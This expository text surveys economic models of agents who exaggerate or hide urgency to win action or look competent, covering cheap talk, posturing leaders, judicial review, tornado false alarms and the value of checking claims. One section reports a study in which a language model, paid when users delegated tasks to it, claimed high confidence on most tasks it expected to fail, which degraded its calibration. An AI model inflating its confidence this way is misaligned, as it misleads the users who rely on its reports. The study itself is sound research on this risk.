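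We can add mistakes to the two-case example. Suppose every real emergency looks like one to the agent, but so does one quiet case in eight. An honest agent claims urgency whenever he thinks there is an emergency, which happens in 30 of every 100 cases. He is right in 20 of them and honestly mistaken in the other 10. A strategic agent still wants action every time, and the second case still matters twice as much as the first. Since honest claims are now less reliable, the overseer believes a claim in the second case only if the agent's reputation is at least 6/7, or about 0.857.

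If nobody made mistakes, an agent with a reputation of 0.9 would be truthful in the first case even if he were strategic. When mistakes are possible, a strategic agent cannot always be truthful in equilibrium. If he were, his false alarms would be no more common than an honest agent's, so the overseer would attribute each one to bad luck. He would then exaggerate, because doing so would not damage his reputation.

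In equilibrium, the agent exaggerates in one of every 14 cases that look quiet to him. That is just often enough for a false alarm to lower his reputation to 6/7, where the overseer is willing to believe his next claim half the time. If he exaggerates, he gains 1 now and has an even chance of gaining 2 later. If he stays silent, he gains nothing now and a certain 2 later, so he is again indifferent.

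| Reputation before the first case | Share of quiet-looking cases in which a strategic agent exaggerates | Reputation after a false alarm | How often the overseer believes the next claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 7% | 0.857 | half the time |
| 0.95 | 31% | 0.857 | half the time |
| 0.98 | 100% | 0.860 | always |

A better reputation leads to more exaggeration here, because the overseer is more willing to attribute a false alarm to bad luck. At a reputation of 0.98, a strategic agent can exaggerate every time and still be believed in the second case. The overseer loses little by trusting such agents, since only 2 in 100 are strategic, but watching their record gives her very little protection.

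Benabou and Laroque conclude that restrictions on trading by insiders may be necessary when people cannot easily verify whether an announcement is truthful. For an agent who claims that a matter is urgent, the equivalent would be to reduce what he gains from action, for example by paying for emergency work out of a budget he does not control.

### An AI agent that reports its confidence

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) uses similar reasoning to study AI agents that report how likely they are to complete a task. The agents report confidence rather than urgency, but the incentives are similar. After hearing the report, a user decides whether to pay the agent a fee for the task or do it herself, which takes more effort but always works. If she pays the agent, it earns the fee whether or not it succeeds.

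Each task is easy or hard for the agent, and only the agent knows which. The agent can still fail at easy tasks and succeed at hard ones. The user wants to delegate only the easy tasks, but she doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or how often it will find her tasks easy. They interact twice. Each time, she either delegates the task or does it herself, and she sees how well the agent does only if she delegates.

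Arghal and colleagues prove that a strategic agent never reports honestly in equilibrium in either round, at least where its report affects its pay. In the final round, it no longer has a reason to protect its reputation. In the first round, the argument above about honest mistakes applies. If the user expected honest reports, she would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck on an easy task, so the agent could claim confidence on a hard task without damaging its reputation.

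How much the agent exaggerates depends on its reputation. If its reputation is good enough to survive a failure, it claims high confidence on every task. If it would lose the user's trust after one failure, it compares the current fee with the next fee multiplied by the chance of failing. It exaggerates on every hard task if the current fee is worth more, and on only some hard tasks if the current fee is worth less. As in the example above, greater patience then changes how often the user forgives a failure, but not how often the agent exaggerates.

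An agent can also protect its reputation by reporting low confidence, because the user will then usually do the task herself and see no failure. Such a report is honest when the task is hard, but the agent may also make it when the task is easy. This happens only in an unusual equilibrium where the user thinks better of an agent that reports low confidence, which requires her to believe that honest agents are a minority.

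The researchers then put a language model in the agent's position and told it its true chance of success on each task. They varied the user's beliefs about the agent and the importance of the current fee, for 100 combinations. The model claimed high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It claimed low confidence on less than 2 per cent of easy tasks.

The model exaggerated less than the theory predicts for a purely strategic agent. Where the only equilibrium was to claim high confidence every time, it did so on about 72 per cent of hard tasks. The reason may be that it underestimated how likely the user was to delegate after a confident report. Its stated estimates averaged 68 per cent, when she was certain to delegate. It also acted as if one failure could ruin its reputation when its reputation was secure.

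In another test, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and estimated its own chance of being right. When asked directly, it reported average confidence of 82 per cent and was right 73 per cent of the time. The game's incentives widened the gap between confidence and accuracy from about 10 percentage points to 19. The difference between its average confidence in right and wrong answers fell from about 29 points to 14, so its reports became less useful for deciding which answers to trust.

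Arghal and colleagues estimate that, because of this behaviour, a user who believed every report would lose 68 per cent of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. About 71 per cent of that loss would remain even if she knew exactly how the agent exaggerated and responded as well as possible, because the reports no longer contain the information she needs. The researchers calculated these losses by combining the model's measured behaviour with their theory. The user in the experiment was a mathematical rule rather than a person.

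In many emergencies, unlike in this game, a refused claim is easier to check than an upheld one. An agent whose claim is true is therefore more likely than the agent in the game to be proved right after a refusal.

### Honest agents who understate urgency

We have so far assumed that honest agents tell the truth, but they also have a reason to keep quiet. In the two-case example without mistakes, an agent with a reputation of 0.6 stays at 0.6 after a true claim but rises to 0.75 after silence. An honest agent who reports a real emergency in the first case therefore loses any chance of being believed in the second.

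In that example, the agent should still report the emergency. Suppose he shares the overseer's aims and gains 1 if she upholds a real emergency in the first case. If he stays silent, there is a 20 per cent chance of an emergency in the second case and an even chance that she believes him. Even if the second case matters twice as much, silence is worth only 0.2 to him. He would hide the first emergency only if the second case mattered to him more than ten times as much as the first and nobody would notice what he had hidden.

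Morris shows how this concern can cause all the information to be lost. In his model, an adviser has imperfect information about which of two situations has occurred and sends a message to a decision maker, who later learns the truth. A good adviser has the same aims as the decision maker and cares about her reputation only so that he will listen to her next time. A bad adviser always wants more of whatever is being decided. Morris's main example is a social scientist who thinks affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism but fears being thought racist if she says so.

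Applied to urgency, the bad adviser is one who always wants a stronger response. Suppose that each adviser's information is right three quarters of the time and that 60 per cent of advisers are good. Good advisers report what they see, while bad ones raise an alarm whenever they see urgency and half the time when they do not. By Morris's formulas, an adviser's reputation then changes as follows:

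| What the adviser reports | What the decision maker later learns | Reputation, starting from 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | it was urgent | 0.56 |
| Urgent | it was not urgent | 0.38 |
| Not urgent | either | 0.75 |

Even a correct alarm lowers the adviser's reputation, because bad advisers raise more alarms of every kind. An adviser who denies a real emergency gains as much reputation as one who correctly reports that there is no emergency.

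If the next decision matters enough, a good adviser will sometimes deny an emergency she believes is real. Fewer alarms then come from good advisers, which makes alarms more suspicious, so bad advisers become less willing to raise them too. The decision maker gives less weight to both alarms and denials, so a good adviser also loses less by sending the wrong message. Morris proves that when the next decision is important enough compared with the current one, the adviser's report conveys no information.

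An honest adviser withholds information to protect his credibility only when the current decision is relatively unimportant. Applied to urgency, this means an honest official should still report a large fire but may keep quiet about a small leak so that people will believe him when something serious happens. This is a problem if the leak is an early sign of something serious.

Watching an adviser's record can help the decision maker, because bad advisers behave better when they want to look good and the decision maker may learn which advisers to trust. Morris finds that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the harm from good advisers hiding what they know. Where the harm is larger, it would be better to give the second case to a decision maker who has not seen what happened in the first.

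The result also depends on what people think bad advisers want. If bad advisers want the opposite of the right decision, as in Sobel's model, telling the truth does not make a good adviser look bad. Good advisers also do better if they can later prove what they saw. An official who fears a reputation for alarmism therefore has reason to keep photographs and logs, which an overseer who wants early warnings has reason to read. The next section covers the different temptations of advisers who want to look competent rather than unbiased.

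### Attackers who wait

An attacker, unlike a fire or a storm, may respond to warnings. *Crying about a strategic wolf* (Kolb and Conitzer, 2020) studies an expert who repeatedly receives imperfect information about whether an adversary can attack. The expert wants to warn a decision maker and also to stay credible for future warnings. The adversary can damage that credibility by delaying the attack.

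Suppose the expert gives 40 warnings and the adversary is able to attack on 20 of those occasions. If he attacks every time he can, half of the warnings come true. If he waits on 10 of those 20 occasions, only a quarter of the warnings come true, although the expert's information is as good as before. An overseer who counts attacks will conclude that the expert has become less reliable.

These delays cause what Kolb and Conitzer call "warning fatigue", but they also make the expert less tempted to exaggerate, because she expects more of her warnings to look false and cannot risk many others. The delays also postpone attacks. Kolb and Conitzer show that a strategic adversary can bring the interests of the expert and the decision maker closer together and leave both better off.

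The expert's ability to exaggerate can sometimes benefit both the expert and the overseer, because it can lead to more defensive action and make the adversary delay longer. This is one of the few results in which exaggeration helps the overseer. It depends on an adversary who reacts to defences, so there is no reason to expect the same benefit from an exaggerated flood warning.

### False alarms that are not exaggerations

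All these models rest on the assumption that the overseer knows how often an honest agent would raise a false alarm. If she underestimates this rate, she will mistake honest agents for exaggerators. This mistake is especially likely with rare disasters, where most justified warnings turn out to be false alarms.

*The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, an online forum post, describes a boy who warns his village of a 5 per cent chance of a wolf. No wolf comes the first two times, and the villagers decide that he is an alarmist. The third time, they ignore him, and the wolf eats them.

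The villagers had learned almost nothing from two false alarms. If the boy's figure of 5 per cent was right, 19 of every 20 such warnings would be false, and 14 false alarms in a row would happen about half the time. It would take 45 in a row for the evidence to favour "there is never a wolf" over "there is a 5 per cent chance each time" by ten to one. If he had said that a wolf was as likely as not, four would have been enough. An overseer can therefore test an agent's claims that a danger is likely fairly quickly, but she may never see enough cases to test his claims about a rare one.

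A commenter on the post points out that the boy might instead shout that there is a wolf whenever he thinks the chance of one is at least 5 per cent. His record would be the same, but the villagers would have good reason to ignore him, as people ignore car alarms that go off too easily. Even if they would want to come for a 5 per cent chance, he would be misleading them about how likely a wolf is.

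False alarms can also reduce compliance even when nobody is misleading anyone. *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) models an authority that receives an imperfect signal of a threat and decides whether to order people out of a building. The people inside see only the order and decide whether to leave.

Suppose there is a real threat on 1 per cent of occasions and the authority's detector is right 90 per cent of the time, whether or not there is a threat. If the authority orders an evacuation each time the detector signals a threat, the threat is real for only about 8 per cent of its orders. Someone who thinks leaving is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is at least 10 per cent will stay inside. If the detector is right 99 per cent of the time, the threat is real for half of the orders, and that person will leave.

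The authority in this model also loses something by ordering an evacuation. If it expects people to stay inside, it gains nothing from the order and might not give one even when the detector indicates a threat. Rigos and colleagues conclude that more accurate detection can prevent large losses, and that authorities should announce drills as drills. An unannounced drill looks the same as a real order, so it makes real orders less believable.

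### Tornado warnings

Tornado warnings in the United States provide some evidence on how people respond to false alarms outside the laboratory. The National Weather Service counts a warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. About three quarters of its warnings meet this definition. The data can show whether people become less willing to act after many false alarms, but not how they respond to a biased agent, because the forecasters have no obvious interest in exaggerating.

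In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that were false). Other things equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent and expected injuries by 14 to 32 per cent. The result held when they measured the ratio over different areas and periods.

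These effects are large, but casualties are indirect evidence because the study did not measure whether people took shelter. Areas with more false alarms may also differ in ways the analysis did not account for.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed people within a month of a tornado warning about what they had done. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios responded differently, which supports a false-alarm effect. But a county's actual ratio did not predict how often people thought false alarms occurred. These results are hard to reconcile with a Bayesian overseer who keeps track of an agent's record. People might be copying neighbours who have stopped taking shelter, or something else about those counties might explain the difference.

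Residents may also count false alarms differently from forecasters. Trainor and colleagues found that people defined "false alarm" in many different ways, and they note that nobody officially tells the public when a warning was false. Someone whose roof was damaged by wind during a tornado warning may think the warning was justified even though no tornado touched down.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no sign of the expected effect in four surveys with 4,162 responses from the southeastern United States. As in the earlier study, people's impressions of the false-alarm ratio were unrelated to the actual ratio in their county. But this time the actual ratio did not predict whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to protect themselves. One possible reason is that people who worry about tornadoes pay more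 attention to both false and accurate warnings, but the surveys do not establish this.

Trainor and colleagues review earlier research on hurricanes and floods, which mostly found that false alarms did not make people less likely to respond. The casualty data are therefore the strongest evidence for a cry-wolf effect, while the evidence on what people believe and do is mixed. An official who withholds a justified warning accepts a definite risk to prevent a loss of credibility that might not happen.

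False alarms also take up people's time. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, worth $2.7 billion a year. Forecasters can reduce false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, but they will then miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take shelter. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters have adopted "a higher threshold for warning". Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and warning times had about equal effects on casualties, so they did not expect moving the threshold in either direction to save lives.

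## Acting boldly to appear competent

An agent who shares all of the overseer's goals may still exaggerate if he also wants to look well informed. An official who orders an evacuation seems to know something others don't, while one who waits may be uninformed. The agent's concern here is a reputation for ability, whereas the previous section mostly covered reputations for honesty.

Fox and Stephenson (2011), in *Judicial Review as a Response to Political Posturing*, call this behaviour posturing. They cite critics who think that elected leaders are prone to it in a crisis, when voters want them to "do something". One critic gives the example of American price controls during the 1970s oil crisis. Fox and Stephenson take no position on whether that policy, or any other, was posturing, because bold action is sometimes right and it is hard to tell when.

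### Why an uninformed leader acts

In their model, the situation is either normal or extraordinary. Drastic action is right only in an extraordinary situation. Voters and the leader both gain 1 if the policy fits the situation and 0 if it doesn't. An able leader knows which situation he faces. An unable leader knows only that he is unable and that the situation is normal with probability p, which is above one half. The voters see what the leader does but do not find out before the election whether he was right. The more likely they think it is that he is able, the better his chance of winning.

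Suppose that p is 0.8 and half of all leaders are able. An unable leader who takes drastic action will be wrong four times out of five. Voters who knew only what he knows would want him to do nothing, so his action is an exaggeration even though he has no bias.

If unable leaders never acted, however, acting would prove ability. Of 1,000 leaders, 500 would be able, and 100 of those would face an extraordinary situation and act. The other 900 would do nothing, and only 400 of them would be able. An unable leader who cares enough about re-election would therefore act, because doing so would raise his reputation from 44 per cent to 100 per cent.

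Action becomes less impressive as more unable leaders take it. If they act in a share π of cases, the chance that a leader is able is

0.2 / (0.2 + π) if he acts and 0.8 / (1.8 − π) if he does not.

An unable leader who cares only about re-election is indifferent between acting and not acting when both give him the same chance of winning, which happens when π is 0.2. He then acts as often as an able leader does, so voters learn nothing about ability from whether a leader acts. Fox and Stephenson prove that this rate is always 1 − p, whatever the share of able leaders, so unable leaders posture less often when real emergencies are rarer.

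Most leaders also care whether the policy is right. Suppose a leader puts weight α on policy and 1 − α on re-election, and his chance of re-election equals his reputation. Acting blindly lowers the chance of a right policy from 0.8 to 0.2, a loss of 0.6α. The most he can gain is (1 − α) × (1 − 0.44), when no other unable leader acts. He never acts once α reaches about 0.48, because the loss is then at least as large as the gain.

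| Weight on policy | Unable leaders act | Reputation after acting | Reputation after doing nothing | Right decisions, all leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50% | 50% | 84% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 63% | 48% | 86% |
| 0.4 | 3% | 85% | 45% | 89% |
| 0.48 or more | never | 100% | 44% | 90% |

Voters lose in two ways from posturing. They get worse decisions, and they find it harder to replace unable leaders with able ones.

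The result depends heavily on voters not learning before the election which situation the leader faced. If they did learn, an unable leader who acted would look able 20 per cent of the time and expose himself the rest of the time, because able leaders never act in a normal situation. If he did nothing, voters would still give him a 50 per cent chance of being able whenever the situation was normal, or 40 per cent on average across both situations. He would therefore do nothing, even if he cared only about re-election, although some unable leaders would still gamble if fewer than a quarter of leaders were able. Posturing is therefore a greater danger when an election is soon, or when the action destroys the evidence that it was needless.

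### A judge who reviews drastic action

Fox and Stephenson then add a judge who can uphold or reverse drastic action before it takes effect. She wants the right policy and does not care about the election. Her own evidence is right with probability greater than one half but less than p, so it could never justify drastic action alone. But the leader's decision to act is also evidence, because he might be an able leader.

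The table shows how she should weigh the two if her evidence is right 70 per cent of the time. The counts are for 1,000 leaders. Justified actions include those of unable leaders who happened to be right.

| Able leaders | Unable leaders act | Justified / needless when her evidence favours action | Justified / needless when her evidence is against it | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 10% | 77 / 12 | 33 / 28 | upholds every action |
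| 1 in 2 | 20% | 84 / 24 | 36 / 56 | follows her own evidence |
| 1 in 10 | 20% | 39 / 43 | 17 / 101 | reverses every action |

When posturing is rare, the judge defers to the leader even if her own evidence is against him. When it is common, she prohibits drastic action even if her evidence supports it. She follows her own evidence only when posturing is between these extremes. If the leader is equally likely to be able or unable, she stops deferring and starts judging for herself when unable leaders act 12 per cent of the time.

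By this reasoning, a poorly informed judge can make decisions worse on average only if she doesn't know how poor her information is, or if leaders behave differently because of her. Leaders do behave differently, because they respond to what they expect her to do.

### Bailout and legitimation

An unable leader who acts to get credit for boldness is less likely to cause a wrong policy if a judge may stop him. Without a judge, acting blindly produces the right policy 20 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent if he does nothing. If he acts and a judge follows evidence that is right 70 per cent of the time, the final policy is also right 70 per cent of the time. Acting blindly then lowers the chance of the right policy by 10 percentage points instead of 60. Fox and Stephenson call this the bailout effect.

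Her rulings also inform voters, which Fox and Stephenson call the legitimation effect. The same judge upholds 70 per cent of drastic actions by able leaders but 38 per cent of those by unable leaders. Suppose both kinds of leader act 20 per cent of the time. Without a judge, a leader who acts has a reputation of 50 per cent. If the judge upholds him, it rises to about 65 per cent, and if she reverses him, it falls to about 33 per cent. An unable leader knows that she will probably reverse him, so he can expect a reputation of about 45 per cent if he acts and 50 per cent if he doesn't.

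Either effect can be larger. Fox and Stephenson's *On-line Appendix* (2011) considers a judge whose evidence is right 78.1 per cent of the time. If leaders care only about re-election, the bailout has no value to them, and review reduces blind action from 20 per cent to about 13.3 per cent. If they put a weight of 0.2 on policy, the bailout matters more, and review increases blind action from 12.0 to 13.0 per cent.

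A judge who reverses every drastic action bails the leader out completely and tells voters nothing. Because the leader's decision no longer affects policy, unable leaders act 20 per cent of the time, however much they care about policy. This can make prohibition self-fulfilling. Suppose that one leader in ten is able and that leaders put a weight of 0.7 on policy. Without a judge, unable leaders would never act, and 82 per cent of decisions would be right. But if everyone expects the judge to prohibit drastic action, unable leaders posture, which gives her a good reason to prohibit it. The normal policy then always stays in place, and it is right 80 per cent of the time. The same judge could equally have deferred, in which case no leader would have postured.

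Sometimes no fixed way of ruling is stable. When the judge's evidence is right 60.1 per cent of the time and leaders care only about re-election, she should defer if unable leaders act in less than 19.9 per cent of cases. They act in 20 per cent of cases if she always defers, so she should follow her own evidence instead, but if she does, they act in only about 19.2 per cent, so she should defer. In equilibrium she must therefore be unpredictable, as the overseer is in Baker and Kornhauser's model of a biased agent.

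The legitimation effect is less well supported than the bailout effect. Fox and Stephenson acknowledge that there is little evidence on how court rulings affect what people think of the officials who made a policy. The effect can also backfire if only leaders with outstanding reputations win elections, because a favourable ruling is then so valuable that a leader who lacks ability may gamble on getting one.

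### When a more competent judge makes decisions worse

Voters may be worse off with a better-informed judge. A judge with better evidence is more willing to rely on it, and once she stops deferring to leaders, she starts to shield them from the consequences of bad policies. The next table uses Fox and Stephenson's examples, with even odds that a leader has high ability and a weight of 0.2 on policy.

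| How often her evidence is right | What she does | Unable leaders act | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | defers | 12.0% | 86.4% |
| 65.1% | defers, or | 12.0% | 86.4% |
| | follows her evidence | 15.9% | 85.3% |
| 70.1% | follows her evidence | 15.2% | 86.3% |
| 78.1% | follows her evidence | 13.0% | 87.7% |

Voters are very slightly worse off with a judge who is right 70.1 per cent of the time than with one who is no more accurate than a coin toss. A judge who is right 78.1 per cent of the time is better than either. At 65.1 per cent there are two equilibria, and the one in which she uses her own judgement is worse by about one percentage point. The example shows that greater competence can hurt voters, but not that it usually does or that the harm is large.

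A judge can make decisions worse even when her evidence is almost always right. In another of Fox and Stephenson's examples, 70 per cent of leaders are able, the weight on policy is 0.4 and the judge's evidence is right 95 per cent of the time. Without her, unable leaders would never take drastic action, and 94 per cent of decisions would be right. With her, in one equilibrium, unable leaders take drastic action about 4 per cent of the time, in effect leaving the decision to the judge, who is better informed. Those actions improve policy on average, but they also mean that the judge can no longer trust every drastic action. She wrongly reverses one in twenty of the justified ones, and the share of right decisions falls to about 93.5 per cent.

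In such cases the judge would do better by her own standards if she could promise to uphold everything, but she has no reason to keep the promise once a leader has acted. Fox and Stephenson suggest this may be one reason courts have developed doctrines that stop them from hearing certain kinds of cases. They also mention simpler reasons, such as reducing the courts' workload and avoiding controversy.

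### Review before or after the action takes effect

Constitutional courts more often review laws that are already in force. Ward and Gabel's *Judicial Review Timing and Legislative Posturing* extends the model to cover this case. The policy lasts two periods, and the judge rules either before the first period or between the two. The election comes at the end in both versions.

A later ruling protects the leader less from the policy consequences of acting blindly. Suppose again that the judge follows evidence that is right 70 per cent of the time. Over the two periods, blind action lowers the leader's policy payoff by 1.2 if there is no judge, by 0.2 if the judge rules at the start and by 0.7 if she rules halfway. Ward and Gabel prove that, for a given way of ruling, unable leaders never posture more under later review and often posture less. The judge can then defer more often, and voters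 can tell able from unable leaders more easily.

Late review, though, lets a needless action do harm until the judge stops it. Leaders who care only about re-election do not mind this harm, so the timing of review does not change how they behave. If a leader is equally likely to be able or not, and the judge is right 78.1 per cent of the time, leaders act blindly in 13.3 per cent of cases whether review is early or late. Policy is right 87.7 per cent of the time with early review and 86.9 per cent with late review. The gap would be wider if late review did not also let an able leader's justified action run for one period before the judge can wrongly stop it.

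Late review does better when leaders care a lot about policy. In the earlier example of self-fulfilling prohibition, unable leaders who put a weight of 0.7 on policy acted because the judge would prevent any harm. With late review, the harm of the first period is certain, so these leaders no longer want to act and the judge has no reason to prohibit drastic action. The share of right decisions rises from 80 to 82 per cent.

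This is the opposite of the earlier conclusion about biased agents, who gain from actions that are hard to undo. An agent who shares the overseer's aims suffers if he makes a mistake that she cannot undo, such as blowing up a house, so he is more careful. An overseer deciding whether agents must ask first therefore needs to know whether they exaggerate because they want the action or because they want to look competent.

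It also matters whether the ruling comes before the election. Fox and Stephenson point out that if the judge rules afterwards, voters cannot learn from her decision. There is then a bailout effect but no legitimation effect, so review makes posturing worse.

### When the overseer can cancel

Overseers often start a drastic measure on an expert's advice and call it off if early news is bad. Liu and Sanyal (2011), in *When Second Opinions Hurt*, show that the option to call it off can lead a poorly informed expert to recommend drastic measures more often. Their expert advises a government on a reform and cares only about looking well informed, so the bailout effect does not contribute to this result.

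The reform is equally likely to be good or bad. A well-informed expert knows which it is, while a poorly informed one has evidence that is right somewhat more than half the time. Each expert knows how well informed he is. If the government keeps the status quo, it never finds out whether the reform would have worked.

When the government cannot cancel a reform, the poorly informed expert is too cautious. He sometimes advises against a reform that his evidence supports, because everybody will know he was wrong if he recommends it and it fails, but nobody can check if he advises against it. When the government can cancel, a mistaken recommendation is less dangerous to him, because the government stops the reform when it gets bad news and then cannot be sure whether the expert or the news was wrong. He therefore recommends the reform more often, and increasingly so as the news becomes less reliable.

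In an invented example, a good reform is worth 100, a bad one loses 40, and starting either costs 70 that the government cannot recover. Half of the experts are well informed, and the others have evidence that is right 60 per cent of the time. Early news about a bad reform is always bad, while early news about a good one is good 93 per cent of the time.

| | Poorly informed expert recommends reform when his evidence supports it | Government's average gain |
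|---|---|---|
| It cannot cancel | 67% | 3.2 |
| It can cancel, but the expert behaves as before | 67% | 3.4 |
| It can cancel, and the expert responds | 79% | 2.9 |

The news is useful, but the harm from the expert's response outweighs its benefit. This happens when poorly informed experts do little better than chance and the news is reliable enough to act on but not highly reliable. If these experts' evidence is good enough, the government wants to hear about it more often, and the option to cancel helps. Where the option hurts, the government might gain by giving the decision to somebody with different preferences who would not cancel.

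Liu and Sanyal's result fits some emergencies better than others because it depends on a cancelled measure leaving the truth unknown. In the version of their model where the truth always comes out, even the poorly informed expert reports honestly. If a mayor calls off an evacuation, everyone learns whether the expert was right when the flood comes or doesn't. But if she stops a quarantine early and the disease fades, people can argue for years about whether the few days of quarantine stopped it.

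### The opposite distortion

Wanting to look competent can also make an agent too cautious. Fox and Stephenson contrast posturing with pandering, in which a leader adopts the policy that voters already think is probably right, even though his own information points the other way. They explain both by arguing that ambitious leaders avoid a policy if less able leaders would naturally favour it more than able leaders do, because choosing it looks like a sign of inability.

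Whether action or inaction looks more competent depends on how much the less able leader knows. Suppose again that 80 per cent of situations are normal, so that an able leader acts in 20 per cent of cases. A less able leader with no information would never act if he cared only about policy. Inaction would then suggest low ability, which gives him a reason to posture. Suppose instead that he has evidence that is right 85 per cent of the time, which is accurate enough to follow. He would then act in 29 per cent of cases, 17 per cent because of correct alarms and 12 per cent because of false ones. Since he would act more often than an able leader, acting would hurt his reputation. If a leader is initially equally likely to be able or less able, the probability that he is able is 41 per cent if he acts and 53 per cent if he does nothing. The less able leader therefore has a reason to ignore a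 warning that he believes.

An overseer who suspects that ambition is distorting an agent's reports should therefore ask how weaker agents in his position would behave if they had no careers to protect. If they would miss emergencies, she should be suspicious of bold action, but if they would raise too many false alarms, she should worry more that he is withholding warnings.

Caution is also the usual result in *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006). An expert sees some evidence about a situation and reports on it, with no direct penalty for any report. An evaluator later learns the truth and compares it with the report to judge how good the expert's information is. The expert wants only to impress her and, in the basic model, does not know his own ability.

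In the simplest case, with two situations and two possible signals, an expert can report honestly only if the likelier situation is not too likely. Suppose the average expert's signal is right 75 per cent of the time. If 60 per cent of situations are normal, an expert who sees a warning sign thinks an emergency is more likely than not, and he says so. If 80 per cent are normal, he still thinks after the warning that the situation is probably normal, so he expects to look better by reporting that all is well. Honest reporting fails once the share of normal situations exceeds 75 per cent, the average expert's accuracy. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that with finer evidence, complete honesty is almost never an equilibrium, so experts convey only part of what they know.

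Experts who know their own ability may exaggerate. Better-informed experts tend to hold more extreme beliefs, because they have more reason to depart from what everyone expected. If the evaluator assumes experts report what they believe, an expert can look better informed by reporting a more extreme belief than he holds. The low-ability leader in Fox and Stephenson's model also knows his own ability, and he copies the bold behaviour of people who know more.

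### An experiment with hidden colours

In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022) tested the simple version of this theory with 94 participants at Bocconi University in Milan. A computer drew a ball from one of two urns, each equally likely. Every ball had a blue or orange shell and a hidden core that was also blue or orange. In the informative urn, the shell always matched the core. In the other, the shell's colour was unrelated to the core's.

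Before each draw, a reporter chose between telling the truth about the colour of the shell and always reporting blue. The reporter then learned the colour and reported to an evaluator, who then saw the core and estimated the chance that the ball had come from the informative urn. The reporter earned more when the estimate was higher, and the evaluator earned more when it was more accurate. Each session had 64 rounds with changing partners. The share of blue cores was 60 per cent in half of the rounds and 80 per cent in the other half.

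To apply the experiment to urgency, we can treat an orange core as an emergency and an orange shell as a warning sign. A reporter who calls an orange shell blue is suppressing a warning. In theory, honesty is possible when 60 per cent of cores are blue but not when 80 per cent are. Meloso and colleagues also ran versions in which a computer played the evaluator. One computer treated every report as honest, and another started with no assumption about reporters' honesty and updated from experience. The table covers rounds in which participants had already played with the same share of blue cores.

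| Blue cores | Truthful plans with human evaluators | With a computer that believed every report | With a computer that learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 49% | 66% | 47% |
| 80% | 37% | 34% | 37% |

As the theory predicts, reporters were more honest when the situation was more uncertain. But even then they planned to suppress about half of the warnings they might see. They told the truth most of the time only when cores were fairly uncertain and the evaluator was certain to trust them. In the experiments with biased agents described earlier, by contrast, people told more of the truth than theory allows.

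About 41 per cent of reporters misreported most of the time in both conditions, and 30 per cent were mostly truthful in both, perhaps because they disliked lying. Only 15 per cent followed the theory's pattern of mostly telling the truth in one condition and mostly misreporting in the other.

Human evaluators misjudged the reporters. When a reporter said blue and the core was orange, evaluators should have allowed for the chance that he had seen an orange shell and hidden it. Given how reporters behaved when 80 per cent of cores were blue, the right estimate after this error was 44 per cent, but evaluators' average estimate was 30 per cent. When 60 per cent were blue, the right estimate was 40 per cent and the average was 35 per cent. Evaluators therefore punished errors more heavily when 80 per cent of cores were blue, even though reporters lied more in that condition. Meloso and colleagues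 can reproduce this pattern by assuming that people mistake accuracy for honesty. When most cores are blue, a reporter who says blue is usually accurate, whatever he saw.

This harshness made suppressing warnings less profitable than it would have been with evaluators who understood the reporters, but it still paid well when 80 per cent of cores were blue. The experiment is good evidence that people hide warnings to look competent. It could not show whether they also invent emergencies, because the rules did not let a reporter who saw a blue shell call it orange.

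## Waiting and checking before deciding

An overseer who doubts a claim of urgency can check it before she decides. Checking protects her from exaggeration without any fine or threat, but it takes time, and in an emergency that time may be worth more than what she learns.

### What a check is worth

Suppose the agent in the running example has a bias of 0.3, so he claims urgency whenever u is above 0.3. If the overseer upholds every claim, she gains 0.05 per claim on average. If she could learn u at once, she would uphold only the four claims in seven that are true and gain about 0.114 per claim. An instant check is therefore worth up to about 0.064 per claim to her.

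If the check takes long enough to destroy 10 per cent of the value of urgent action, acting is worth 0.9u − 0.6 to her by the time she knows u, instead of u − 0.6. She gets less from every claim she upholds, and she refuses claims with u between 0.6 and 0.67, which were worth acting on when they arrived but no longer are. Her gain falls to about 0.071 per claim. She gets 0.05 by upholding blindly, so the check is worth only 0.021. If the delay destroys 20 per cent, her gain falls to 0.036, which is less than she gets by upholding blindly, so she should turn down the check even if it is free.

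The table repeats the calculation for other biases. Each figure compares checking every claim with her best option without checking, which is to uphold every claim when the bias is 0.4 or less and refuse every claim when it is higher.

| Bias | Value of an instant check, per claim | If delay destroys 10% | If delay destroys 20% | She stops checking when delay destroys more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
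| 0.2 | 0.033 | −0.017 | −0.058 | 7% |
| 0.3 | 0.064 | 0.021 | −0.014 | 16% |
| 0.4 | 0.100 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.089 | 0.056 | 0.028 | 40% |

Checking helps the overseer most when the agent's bias is 0.4, where she gains nothing by either upholding without a check or refusing. If the agent is less biased, even a short delay does more harm than his exaggerations. If he is more biased, she would refuse if she couldn't check, so she gives up no gain by waiting, and checking helps until the delay is so long that no case is worth acting on afterwards.

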